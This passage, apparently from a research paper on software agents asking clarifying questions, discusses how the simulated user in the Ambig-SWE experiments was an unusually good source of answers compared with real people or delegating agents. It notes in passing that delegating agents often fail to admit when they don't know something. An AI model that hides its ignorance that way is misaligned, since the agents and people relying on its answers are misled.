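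The simulated users in these experiments are unusually good sources of answers. Ambig-SWE's user had the complete issue, the developers' discussion and the list of files, replied at once and never lost patience. It was also told to admit when it didn't know, which delegating agents often fail to do. Asking is therefore likely to help less when a subagent asks another agent. But the simulated user could only repeat what it had been given, while a person, or a delegating agent with the right tools, can run the program again and copy out the error message.
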